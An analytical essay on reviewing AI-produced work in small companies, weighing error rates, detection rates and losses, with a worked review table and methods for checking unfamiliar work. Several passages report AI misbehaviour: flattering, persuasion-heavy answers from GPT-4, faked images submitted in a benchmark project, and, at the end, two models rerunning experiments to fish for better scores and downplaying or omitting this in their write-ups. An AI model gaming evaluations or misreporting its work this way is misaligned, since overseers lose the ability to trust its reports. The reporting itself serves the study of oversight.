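Other warnings have done less. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), detailed labels changed what people thought of an AI that flatters its users, but they remained just as susceptible to its advice. People who spot an AI's false claims may not become warier of it. In two experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people resisted many of an unhelpful assistant's false claims, but without feedback they later trusted it as much as other people trusted a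 helpful one.

A similar shift can occur when the reviewer is an AI. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. On average, the models caught at least 99% of the errors, regardless of how much detail a recommendation included about how it had been checked. But as that detail increased, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to 96%. The two Anthropic models barely changed. A company that counted only the errors caught would have noticed no difference. Overall accuracy can also mislead. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that it can stay the same while the way AI presents its advice shifts people's thresholds.

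Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a person can do this only if they meet four conditions. The founder meets three of them fairly well. They can refuse to sign the contract (*causal power*), can decide to refuse and follow through (*self-control*), and want to protect the company (*fitting intentions*), though perhaps a little less when a large sale depends on the signature. They lack the fourth, *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. A stricter reading rule may help with self-control and intentions, but not with epistemic access.

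*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on these conditions in a framework for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis. Under this framework, several people can share oversight. An operator might watch individual outputs while a specialist takes the borderline cases and developers look for patterns over time. The paper also warns that poor oversight can create an illusion of control, in which someone is responsible for preventing harm but has no real ability to prevent it. A founder who approves contracts they can't judge is in roughly that position.

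More effort can still help people who miss errors because they never look, as the payments and feedback did in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments. Sterz and colleagues also don't require expert knowledge. A person can be ignorant about parts of the situation if they still know enough to reduce the risk. A founder who knows that a bad liability clause can ruin a company, and that a lawyer can recognise one, knows enough to call the lawyer. The objection therefore applies to the founder's reading as a way to find legal errors, and much less to other kinds of oversight.

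### When the AI is better than the operator

Reviewers who find few errors can still do harm, because they also make changes. If the AI is better at the work than they are, many of those changes will make it worse. The technology specialists at IG who cut the marketing out of marketing articles are a likely example.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI did alone and together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations. But where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

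Two tasks that they take from a single set of experiments show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. In the hotel review task, people did much better with the AI than without it, but the AI alone would have done better still. An operator in an unfamiliar field is more likely to resemble the people in that task than those in the bird task.

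Those experiments mostly tested older systems that sort things into categories. The same researchers now run *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a continually updated analysis of generative AI experiments that uses AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it contained 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, with much the same overall result. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that could also be made with AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average poorly predicts the result for any particular job. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it probably understates how often current AI does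 better than people.

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when less experienced people simply follow the AI. The researchers asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 advised them in four of the five rounds, on tasks chosen so that it was right 80% of the time.

| Average over all rounds | Online recruits | Trained tutors |
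| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments | 74.7% | 71.2% |
| Wrong, on tasks the AI got right | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Wrong, on tasks the AI got wrong | 74.4% | 66.0% |

The recruits were more accurate overall because they overrode the AI less often when it was right. Anyone who had followed it every time would have scored 80%. But the recruits also let through more of its mistakes, so which group reviewed better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. On these averages, the tutors are the better reviewers if letting an AI mistake through does more than about three times as much harm as spoiling a correct answer. That may well be the case for a contract but not for a routine sales email.

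The study is weaker evidence about expertise than it looks. Everyone first took a short training module, and in the round without AI the tutors scored 69.6% and the recruits 71.4%, so the tutors had no measurable advantage. The difference between the groups may reflect confidence more than knowledge. Written explanations from the AI made people more likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong, without clearly improving their accuracy. This again looks like a change in people's threshold for agreeing with the AI.

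One reply is that the operator and the AI can do different jobs. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments tended to show better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments could explain this. The founder can check the facts of the deal and leave the legal wording alone.

Another reply is that most experiments give people no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people received both this feedback and the AI's explanations, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to fall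 0.31 short. None of the experiments deliberately varied the feedback, so it may not have caused the difference. Feedback after each case would also be hard to arrange for contracts, where it comes so slowly.

Someone can also combine separate judgments from people and AI. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that mixed groups of medical professionals and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone, because their errors differed and partly cancelled out. This works because the professionals know medicine. The founder's separate opinion on liability law would add little to the AI's, while a lawyer's could add a lot.

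### How experts fail

Experts often miss errors in their own field. Ma and colleagues found that most of the experts who trained a model missed the label leakage. The founder who sends the contract to a lawyer therefore can't be sure that the lawyer will catch what the founder misses.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured this with planted errors. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, using a 1-to-5 scale. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these alterations were usable as planted errors. The reviewers were told to verify the AI but didn't know that any of its scores had been altered.

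The reviewers objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's sound scores. At those rates, they would catch four or five of the ten errors in the 100 contracts and raise nine false alarms. The skilled reviewer in the invented example catches eight errors while also raising nine false alarms. With their level of ability, the real reviewers would have to be suspicious enough to raise about 35 false alarms to catch eight. They caught larger errors more often, objecting to 55% of those that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two.

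Reviewers also seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% of them where the AI's score contained a planted error and 17% where it was sound. Keeping their score was often right when the AI's contained an error, but may have been under-reliance on the AI when its score was sound, since reviewers' average accuracy improved after they saw its comments. But accuracy might have improved on a second attempt anyway, and nobody rescored the videos without AI.

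One biology video in the study put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI caught the error, but all twelve reviewers had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The study defined an "expert" as anyone with a degree and some teaching experience, and at least some of the experts reviewing that video were working in an unfamiliar field. The founder could make the same mistake by asking a divorce lawyer to review a software contract.

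Experts can follow a wrong AI even in their own field. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience made the drop smaller but didn't prevent it. People also seem to check less when an AI is usually right. In a 2022 study the paper describes, recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

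Habit may also hurt experts. The blogger rlsutter argues in *Domain expertise doesn't save you from bad AI output* that specialists learn what errors look like from other people's work, and that AI makes different ones. For example, an invented citation with a plausible journal, authors and date doesn't look like a careless junior's mistake. This is an opinion, but it is believable.

Experts can also err by trusting AI too little. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice and never told them who was right. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of the advice as the session went on, although all of it was appropriate. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the advice against their own opinions, and the decline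 was smaller when the AI stayed silent on some decisions. Because participants rated their own expertise, some who considered themselves experts presumably were not.

The company has to choose between an expert and the founder, and the experienced radiologists were misled less than the inexperienced ones. Many of the experts' failures came from trust, fatigue or the wrong specialism, and a company can make those failures less likely. It can pick a lawyer who handles software contracts, and it can avoid sending 40 pages on a Friday evening with a request for a quick look. Similar steps would not make up for the founder's lack of knowledge of contract law. The company should still treat the lawyer's approval as evidence that the contract is sound, and plan for the lawyer to miss something.

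### Familiarity or the size of the loss

Familiarity may be the wrong thing to look at, even if all of this is true. In the earlier example, two in every 100 code changes and eight in every 100 contracts went out with an error. Suppose the code handles payments, where an error costs $50,000, and the contracts are simple confidentiality agreements, where an error costs $500. Uncaught errors then cost an average of $1,000 per code change and $40 per agreement. An extra hour of review should probably go to the code, even though it is the more familiar work. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they don't include how well the operator knows the field in their definition.

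This objection is largely right, but familiarity still matters. It affects both how many errors survive and whether the operator can estimate the loss at all. The engineers know that a payment bug is serious. The founder may read a clause that gives the customer ownership of the software and think it's routine, and the founder's estimate of the loss will then be further off than any estimate of the error rate.

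Anyone can see some of the signs that a large loss is possible. The founder can tell how much money the deal involves, whether a signature binds the company, and whether the company could back out. Those signs are a reasonable guide to which documents deserve attention. The founder's familiarity with the subject is then more useful for deciding who should review them.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

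AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether checking work is usually much easier than producing it, and the answer bears on all of these objections. If checking is much easier, people can delegate safely even in fields where they could never do the work themselves. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth attributes roughly the view that checking is much easier to Paul Christiano and rejects it. Wentworth thinks this disagreement explains why Christiano is more hopeful about handing AI much of the research on making AI systems do what people want. The essay gives Wentworth's best guess at what Christiano believes, so it isn't a reliable statement of Christiano's own position.

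Wentworth's main evidence comes from the objects in his house. He believes that if he picked one at random, such as his keyboard, water bottle or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws. He expects delegated work to go wrong in the same way, because the person delegating doesn't know what to pay attention to.

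In the comments he adds harder cases. Even with a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was best for him, he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about what he values. If he hired a contractor to write part of an app, software tools could in principle prove that the code did what he wanted, but stating precisely what he wanted could take as much work as writing the code. And if 100 people each build one part of an expensive product and it fails at launch, a worker may still be unable to tell whether their own part was sound.

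Some readers disagreed. One pointed out that a mathematical proof is probably much easier to check than an air conditioner, so the answer depends on the field. Another said that when he looks into popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he hadn't appreciated. He also argued that a buyer only needs a refrigerator that makes life better, even if somebody could have improved it. That is a good point about refrigerators, where a hidden flaw usually wastes a little electricity or causes minor inconvenience, but a hidden flaw in a contract may ruin the company.

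Two other comments help explain why checking can be the harder job. A person who checks work has to cope with whatever methods someone else used, while the person who produces it can stick to methods they understand. The most dangerous work is work the reviewer feels sure about but has misunderstood, because a reviewer who knows they can't follow something can reject it or ask for an explanation. The second commenter thought such misunderstandings were rare with a good reviewer, but they are probably common when a founder reads a fluently written contract.

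Each view seems right about some kinds of work. The view Wentworth attributes to Christiano fits work that can be tested without relying on the operator's knowledge. A computer can check a formal proof, anyone can compare a quotation with its source, and the founder can add up a column of figures without knowing accounting. The view also fits code to the extent that independent tests cover it, though passing them doesn't show that the code is secure.

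Wentworth's view fits contracts and business strategy better. A missing clause may not matter until a dispute years later, and a company that follows one strategy never sees how another would have turned out. Interdisciplinary research appears similar, since *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* reports that researchers found AI output hardest to verify in the fields where they needed it most. Sales emails fall in between, because replies show whether an email persuades people but not whether it promises something the company can't deliver.

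### More protection without more reading

Hardly anyone who buys a refrigerator could inspect its wiring, but few people worry about it, because safety standards, a warranty and the complaints of thousands of earlier buyers protect them. The founder's AI-drafted contract comes with none of these protections. A small team does need more protection in unfamiliar fields, but it need not come from the operator reading more.

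For the software company, that protection could be a template from a lawyer, a limit on the size of deal it will sign using an AI-drafted contract, or a rule that every contract above a certain value goes to a lawyer, however sound it looks. The founder should still read the contract once, with the customer's emails open, to check that it describes the deal they made.

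## How to decide which work to review and who should review it

A rule that sends every contract above a certain value to a lawyer needs a figure for that value, and the team faces the same choice for its code, emails and plans. Rough estimates and some multiplication are enough to make it:

1. List the kinds of AI output the team uses. Split a kind in two if its errors cost very different amounts, as with code that handles payments and code that moves a button.
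2. For each kind, estimate the error rate *p* and the loss *L*, and note whether the team could undo the harm.
3. For each possible reviewer, estimate the detection rate *d* and the cost *c* of one review, including the reviewer's time.
4. Work out what each review is worth, and compare.

Being able to undo harm reduces the loss only if somebody notices the harm in time. The founder could ask a customer to amend a bad clause a week after signing, but only after realizing that it is bad. In an unfamiliar field, it is safer to treat harm as permanent unless something like a crash or a customer's complaint will reveal it early.

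### The value of a review

If nobody reviews a piece of work, its errors cost *p* × *L* on average. A reviewer who finds and fixes a share *d* of them saves *p* × *d* × *L*. Subtracting the cost of the review gives its value:

V = p·d·L − c

The numbers below are illustrative, and gloomier about both the engineer and the founder than the earlier examples.

| Review | p | d | L | c | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
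| An engineer reads a code change | 0.10 | 0.7 | $1,000 | $50 | $20 |
| The founder reads a contract | 0.15 | 0.1 | $20,000 | $100 | $200 |
| A lawyer reads the contract | 0.15 | 0.7 | $20,000 | $600 | $1,500 |

Errors in an unreviewed contract cost the company $3,000 on average. The lawyer saves 70% of that, or $2,100, and charges $600. The founder catches only one error in ten, but the founder's review is still worth ten times as much as the engineer's good one because contract errors cost so much more.

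The team should judge each extra review by what it adds. Suppose a second reading of the contract costs another $100 and raises the founder's detection rate from 0.10 to 0.12. The second reading saves an expected 0.15 × 0.02 × $20,000 = $60, which is $40 less than it costs.

The same test applies to using both reviewers. After the lawyer has finished, 4.5% of contracts still contain an error. If the founder catches a tenth of those, the founder's reading saves $90 and costs $100. However, the founder mostly catches mistakes about the deal, which the lawyer can't see. If the founder catches only mistakes of that kind, the reading is still worth the full $200.

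In the earlier example of 1,000 code changes and two contracts a year, the company gains $20,000 from having engineers review the code and $3,000 from having a lawyer review the contracts. But each dollar spent on the lawyer returns a net $2.50, compared with 40 cents for the engineers. If the budget is tight, the company should pay for review of the contracts, the work it understands least, before review of the code, though most of the reviewing hours will still go to code.

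The formula so far leaves out the harm that reviewers do. If *f* is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer spoils, and *h* is the average harm each time, then:

V = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·h − c

Suppose the founder deletes a protective clause from one sound contract in ten, at an average cost of $2,000. These mistakes reduce the value of the founder's review by 0.85 × 0.1 × $2,000 = $170, to $30. If the founder made this mistake in one sound contract in eight, the company would be better off without the review. The founder can reduce *h* to the cost of asking the lawyer a question by writing doubts in the margin instead of deleting anything.

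*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a nearly identical rule for entries that software reads from financial documents. Review pays if

q < 1 − r − c/L

where *q* is the chance that an entry is correct and *r* is the chance that it is wrong after review. For the founder's contract, *q* is 0.85 and the right-hand side is 1 − 0.135 − 0.005 = 0.86. The reading passes by 0.01, which on a $20,000 loss is the same $200. Written this way, the rule shows how thin the founder's margin is. If the founder introduced a new $20,000 error into one contract in a hundred, the reading would be worth nothing.

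### When the ranking changes

On these numbers, the founder alone is never the best choice, whatever the size of the contract, because the lawyer costs six times as much but catches seven times as many errors. The lawyer is worth more than the founder once the loss exceeds about $5,600, since the lawyer catches an extra 60% of the errors for an extra $500, and 0.15 × 0.6 × $5,556 = $500. The lawyer's review pays for itself from a loss of about $5,700, and the founder's only from about $6,700. Nobody should therefore review the contract if the loss is below $5,700, and the lawyer should review it if the loss is higher.

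Other changes reorder the whole list:

| Change to the example | Engineer, code | Founder, contract | Lawyer, contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $20 | $200 | $1,500 |
| An error in the contract costs $5,000 | $20 | −$25 | −$75 |
| Only 2% of contracts contain an error | $20 | −$60 | −$320 |
| The code handles payments, and an error costs $50,000 | $3,450 | $200 | $1,500 |

If the potential loss is small or the error rate is low, both contract reviews lose money, and the lawyer's review loses more. The engineer's review ranks first if the code handles payments.

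Nobody at the company knows these inputs precisely, so it often helps more to ask how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. With the other numbers fixed, the lawyer is worth hiring as long as more than 4.3% of contracts contain an error, or as long as the lawyer catches more than 20% of the errors. The reviewers in the teaching-video experiment objected to 44% of the planted errors, so even they would exceed the 20% threshold if they fixed what they found.

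Finding an error does no good if nobody can correct it. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test from 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and there was time to review only one in five. One review queue put the answers most likely to be wrong first. The other also weighed how easily a reviewer could fix the error and how much it mattered. The two queues caught almost the same number of wrong answers. But after every repair that the source documents allowed, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained with the first queue and 71.6% with the second.

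The improvement came mostly from correcting wrong figures, which a reviewer can do from the table. In the run that Park and colleagues break down by type of error, the second queue never reached the answers that overstated the scope of a finding. Weighted by severity, it left more error in place than the first. A team that ranks its work by how fixable the errors are could make the same mistake, correcting the numbers in a business plan without examining its main assumption. The test also gave no credit for withdrawing a bad answer, whereas the founder can refuse to sign a contract that nobody knows how to fix.

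### How much checking to do

So far each review has had a fixed length, but a reader can stop after five minutes or carry on for an hour. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team whose AI drafts wait in line for the same people's attention. Their reviewers glance at a draft, judge the chance that it contains an error, and check it only if that chance is above a threshold:

threshold = cost of reviewer time ÷ (effectiveness of review × cost of an escaped error)

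Setting V to zero in the simpler formula gives *p* = *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*), which has the same form. Checking is worthwhile at lower risks when errors are expensive or the reviewer is good at catching them, and only at higher risks when the reviewer's time is expensive. In the example, the thresholds are 7.1% for the engineer, 5% for the founder and 4.3% for the lawyer.

Bartolucci and Vivo add that reviewer time is worth more when more work is waiting. When they made risky drafts more common in a simulation, the queue grew, and the best threshold for reviewing a draft rose from about an 11% chance of error to 33%. Busy reviewers would then let through unchecked drafts with nearly a one-in-three chance of error, just as such drafts became more common. This need not be laziness, since each minute of checking delays everything else in the queue. In the last week of a quarter, an hour spent reviewing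 a contract might cost the founder $400 in delayed sales, more than the $300 it saves. A lawyer's fee doesn't rise when the founder is busy, which is another reason to pay for outside review.

Teams that don't choose what to skip end up reviewing everything too quickly. Reading 1,000 code changes for half an hour each takes 500 hours. Engineers with 300 hours can leave 400 changes unread or spend 18 minutes on each of the 1,000. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, cites evidence from patent offices about the second option. After examiners were promoted and had less time for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. The engineers would probably do better to leave the 400 least important changes unread.

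In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, each extra minute of checking also catches fewer errors than the last, and the reviewer can't catch some errors however long the review lasts. The founder's two readings fit this pattern. If the first catches 10% of the errors and the second brings the total to 12%, then each reading finds 80% of the errors the founder could still find, and the total can never pass 12.5%. Unlimited rereading would add at most $75 to the value of the first reading, before counting the founder's time.

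*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a similar curve without the ceiling, so a reviewer who keeps looking eventually finds every error. In its example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to sort out if it escapes. Checking then saves time overall only if more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, a reviewer who knows the true error rate and checks for the best length of time will miss an error in 0.85% of drafts. A better AI therefore saves this reviewer time but doesn't reduce the share of finished work that contains errors until its own error rate falls below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile.

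He tested parts of this on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked one-page briefs containing figures from company filings. Some briefs had one planted error. The reviewer could look up lines in the original statements, and its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which were enough to cover every line.

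In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the reviewer had the correct rate, no finished brief contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. By the experiment's stated times, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later trouble per brief. Warning the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. It did correct every error that its lookups exposed.

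The reviewer was therefore able to find the errors but went wrong because it had a false belief about *p*. A founder who has heard that AI hardly ever makes legal mistakes may stop checking for the same reason, and so may an AI reviewer whose instructions praise the drafter. The experiment covers one AI model on one task, and the task was easy to check because every figure had a correct value in a filing. The founder has no such document to compare a liability clause with, so the ceiling in Bartolucci and Vivo's curve is more realistic for contracts.

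A team can also pay for a review of only part of the work. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) splits the peer review of research papers into ten aspects, such as originality and the rigour of the evidence, and assigns the human reviewer those where the AI's assessment is least certain. Suppose a lawyer could catch 60% of the errors in the contract by reading only the clauses on liability, ownership and termination, for $250. That would be worth $1,550, slightly more than the full review. The lawyer should choose the clauses, since the founder doesn't know where the errors usually are.

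### Where an error rate can come from

The founder's experience is a poor source for *p*. As *Flow-by-Flow* points out, an organisation sees only the errors that it detects. If 15 in 100 contracts contain an error and the founder catches a tenth of those errors, the founder will see one or two and may conclude that the error rate is 1.5%. At that rate the lawyer's review appears to lose $390, so the founder decides against it. The engineers catch seven of the ten faulty changes in every 100, so their estimate is much closer to the true rate. A team that uses its own estimates in the formula will review too little in the fields it knows least, so it needs to get *p* for those fields from someone else.

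Published tests of AI on paid work are one such source. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) collected 240 freelance projects in 23 categories of work, each with the client's instructions and a professional's finished version. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best AI agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each passed on about 21%.

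It would be a mistake to subtract 41.3% from 100% and use 0.59 as the error rate for a contract:

- **The projects are large.** The median one took a professional 11.5 hours. Many involve design, video or audio, and a two-page agreement has far fewer places to go wrong.
- **Failing is different from containing an error that matters.** A design can be free of mistakes and still fall short of the professional's. A project that passed could also contain an error that the evaluators missed in the time they had.
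- **The index leaves out work that takes time to judge.** Mazeika and colleagues excluded search engine optimisation, for example, because the results take time to appear. Many sales campaigns and most business strategies have the same problem.
- **The score goes out of date quickly.** It rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, and it differs twofold between leading models released in the same year.

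Bartolucci and Vivo warn more generally that benchmark scores don't translate directly into the quantities in a model like theirs. The index is still a useful check on optimism. A founder who assumes that AI gets professional work right 99% of the time should want a reason to believe that contracts are so much easier than the projects in the index.

A company can better estimate how often AI makes mistakes on its work by testing AI on that work. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round with six models, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's staff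 could grade the results because the work was their own, so this method suits the company's code but not its contracts, which its staff can't grade.

Using another AI to grade the work can give badly misleading results. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the Remote Labor Index, tried replacing its human evaluators with AI. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the AI graders ranked the models in roughly the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of about two and a half. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the 3D model. An AI grader may therefore help a team choose between two AI systems, but its scores are a poor basis for *p*.

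For contracts, the founder can probably get the best first estimate by asking the lawyer how many of the last few AI drafts they saw needed a change that mattered. The company can replace that estimate with its own figures once it starts measuring error and detection rates on its documents.

### Losses the company could not survive

The formula uses average losses, so it doesn't account for a single loss large enough to bankrupt a company. Suppose one contract has a 15% chance of an error that costs $20,000, and another has a 0.15% chance of an error that costs $2 million. Both have an expected loss of $3,000, so the formula gives $1,500 for a lawyer's review of either one. A company with $400,000 in the bank could absorb the $20,000 loss many times, but the $2 million loss would bankrupt it.

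Review alone also gives too little protection against losses of this kind. If 15% of contracts contained an error that could close the company and the lawyer caught 70% of them, 4.5% of contracts would still go out with such an error. After ten contracts, there would be a 37% chance that at least one had gone out with such an error. Not every error leads to a lawsuit, but few founders would accept that risk. The company should first try to reduce the potential loss by capping its liability, buying insurance, or turning the deal down.

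A clean record can't justify skipping the check either. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that rare, high-consequence failures may need more observations than a team will ever collect. By Lijo's rule of thumb, a team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below a threshold if it checks about three divided by that threshold outputs and finds no errors. For a $2 million loss, the lawyer's threshold is 0.043%, so the company would need about 7,000 contracts in a row without an error before it could stop sending them to the lawyer.

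The timing of a review matters most when the harm can't be reversed. Jarmak advises placing the human check where it can still change the outcome, since a check after an irreversible step can only document the result. For a contract, that means before it is signed and before the founder tells the customer that the terms are agreed. Jarmak also keeps a separate record for each kind of action, much as Grove judged subordinates by their record with each task. A run of trouble-free confidentiality agreements is therefore no reason to supervise an AI system less on a contract that could close the company.

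### A review table for the five-person company

The company can put all of this on one page and revisit it when it changes AI models, takes on a new kind of work, or runs into an unexpected problem. The numbers are again illustrative, the values leave out false alarms, and the last column includes protections other than review. For payment code, a second engineer who catches 70% of the errors the first one missed would add another $1,000, or less if the two tend to miss the same errors. For the pricing plan, an outside consultant who charges $1,500 and catches 40% of the errors would leave the company $700 worse off, so the founder and an engineer check the plan themselves.

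| AI output | p | L | Can the team undo the harm? | Reviewer (d, c) | V | What the company does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract that could close the company | Any | Ruinous | No | Lawyer | Not used | Caps the liability or declines the deal. The lawyer reads every draft before anyone agrees to terms. |
| Code that handles payments | 0.10 | $50,000 | Partly, through refunds | Engineer (0.7, $50) | $3,450 | Two engineers read it before release. |
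| Ordinary customer contract | 0.15 | $20,000 | Rarely, after signing | Lawyer (0.7, $600) | $1,500 | The lawyer reads the terms. The founder checks the facts of the deal. |
| Pricing plan | 0.20 | $10,000 | Slowly | Founder and an engineer (0.2, $200) | $200 | They check the costs, then try the prices on a few new customers. |
| Email to the whole customer list | 0.10 | $3,000 | Partly, with a correction | Engineer (0.5, $20) | $130 | An engineer checks every claim about the product. |
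| Ordinary code change | 0.10 | $1,000 | Yes, usually within a day | Engineer (0.7, $50) | $20 | An engineer reads it. In busy weeks, the least important changes go unread. |
| Email to one customer | 0.10 | $100 | Yes, with an apology | Engineer (0.5, $10) | −$5 | The founder sends it without a second reader. |
| Standard confidentiality agreement | 0.05 | $500 | Usually | Founder (0.1, $100) | −$98 | The founder fills in a template that a lawyer approved once. |

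## Ways to check work in a field you do not know

In the company's review table, the founder catches one in ten contract errors, and rereading the contract barely helps. The founder can do better by comparing the draft with something other than their own knowledge, such as a source, an official checklist, a second AI or a specialist. If 15% of contracts contain an error and a missed error costs $20,000, each percentage point added to the detection rate is worth $30 per contract. An hour of the founder's time costs $100, so spending an hour on a contract pays for itself if it raises the detection rate by a little over three points. The methods below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

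### Questioning the AI that did the work

The easiest check is to ask the AI whether its answer is right. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees tried this while using GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When the consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its choice, it produced more statistics in favour of the same brand. When they pressed harder, it apologised and flattered them but kept its recommendation. Further questions brought a wider mix of arguments, until the conversation resembled a sales pitch.

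Randazzo says that users end up persuaded or worn down, but Walsh doesn't say how many consultants gave in. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business case may not have a correct answer. If it doesn't, defending a recommendation isn't wrong.

In one experiment, questioning an AI adviser helped people tell good advice from bad, but a wrong adviser still often talked them out of a right answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge COVID-19 claims with known answers. In one version, each person recorded an answer, questioned a single AI adviser over three rounds, and answered again. The researchers told the adviser which side to argue, and about half the time it was the wrong side. People who began with the right answer and heard the adviser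 argue against it still had the right answer at the end in only 49% of sessions. People who began with the wrong answer and heard the adviser argue for the right one switched in 75% of sessions.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) let the AI give its own opinion, as it would at work. They asked 192 people two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, cross-examined GPT-3.5 with the help of written tips, then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by copying the AI's original answers.

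Some of the questioning worked. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer although the AI's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these they caught the AI contradicting itself, or pieced the answer together from several questions. In another 20, the AI simply gave the right answer when asked again. That suggests a better procedure than asking "are you sure?":

1. Start a new conversation, so that the AI can't see its earlier answer.
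2. Ask about a specific consequence in neutral words, such as "If the service is down for a week, what does the supplier owe?"
3. Ask again in another new conversation, this time from the customer's side.
4. If the answers differ, check the point elsewhere. If they match, don't count that as approval.

Asking the AI the same question several times takes five minutes and catches answers that change between attempts. It misses any mistake the AI makes every time, and it will probably catch less as models become more consistent.

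An AI's report on its own work needs similar caution. In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each to invent a better way of training AI models. The benchmark was a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described this at the time as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up entirely.

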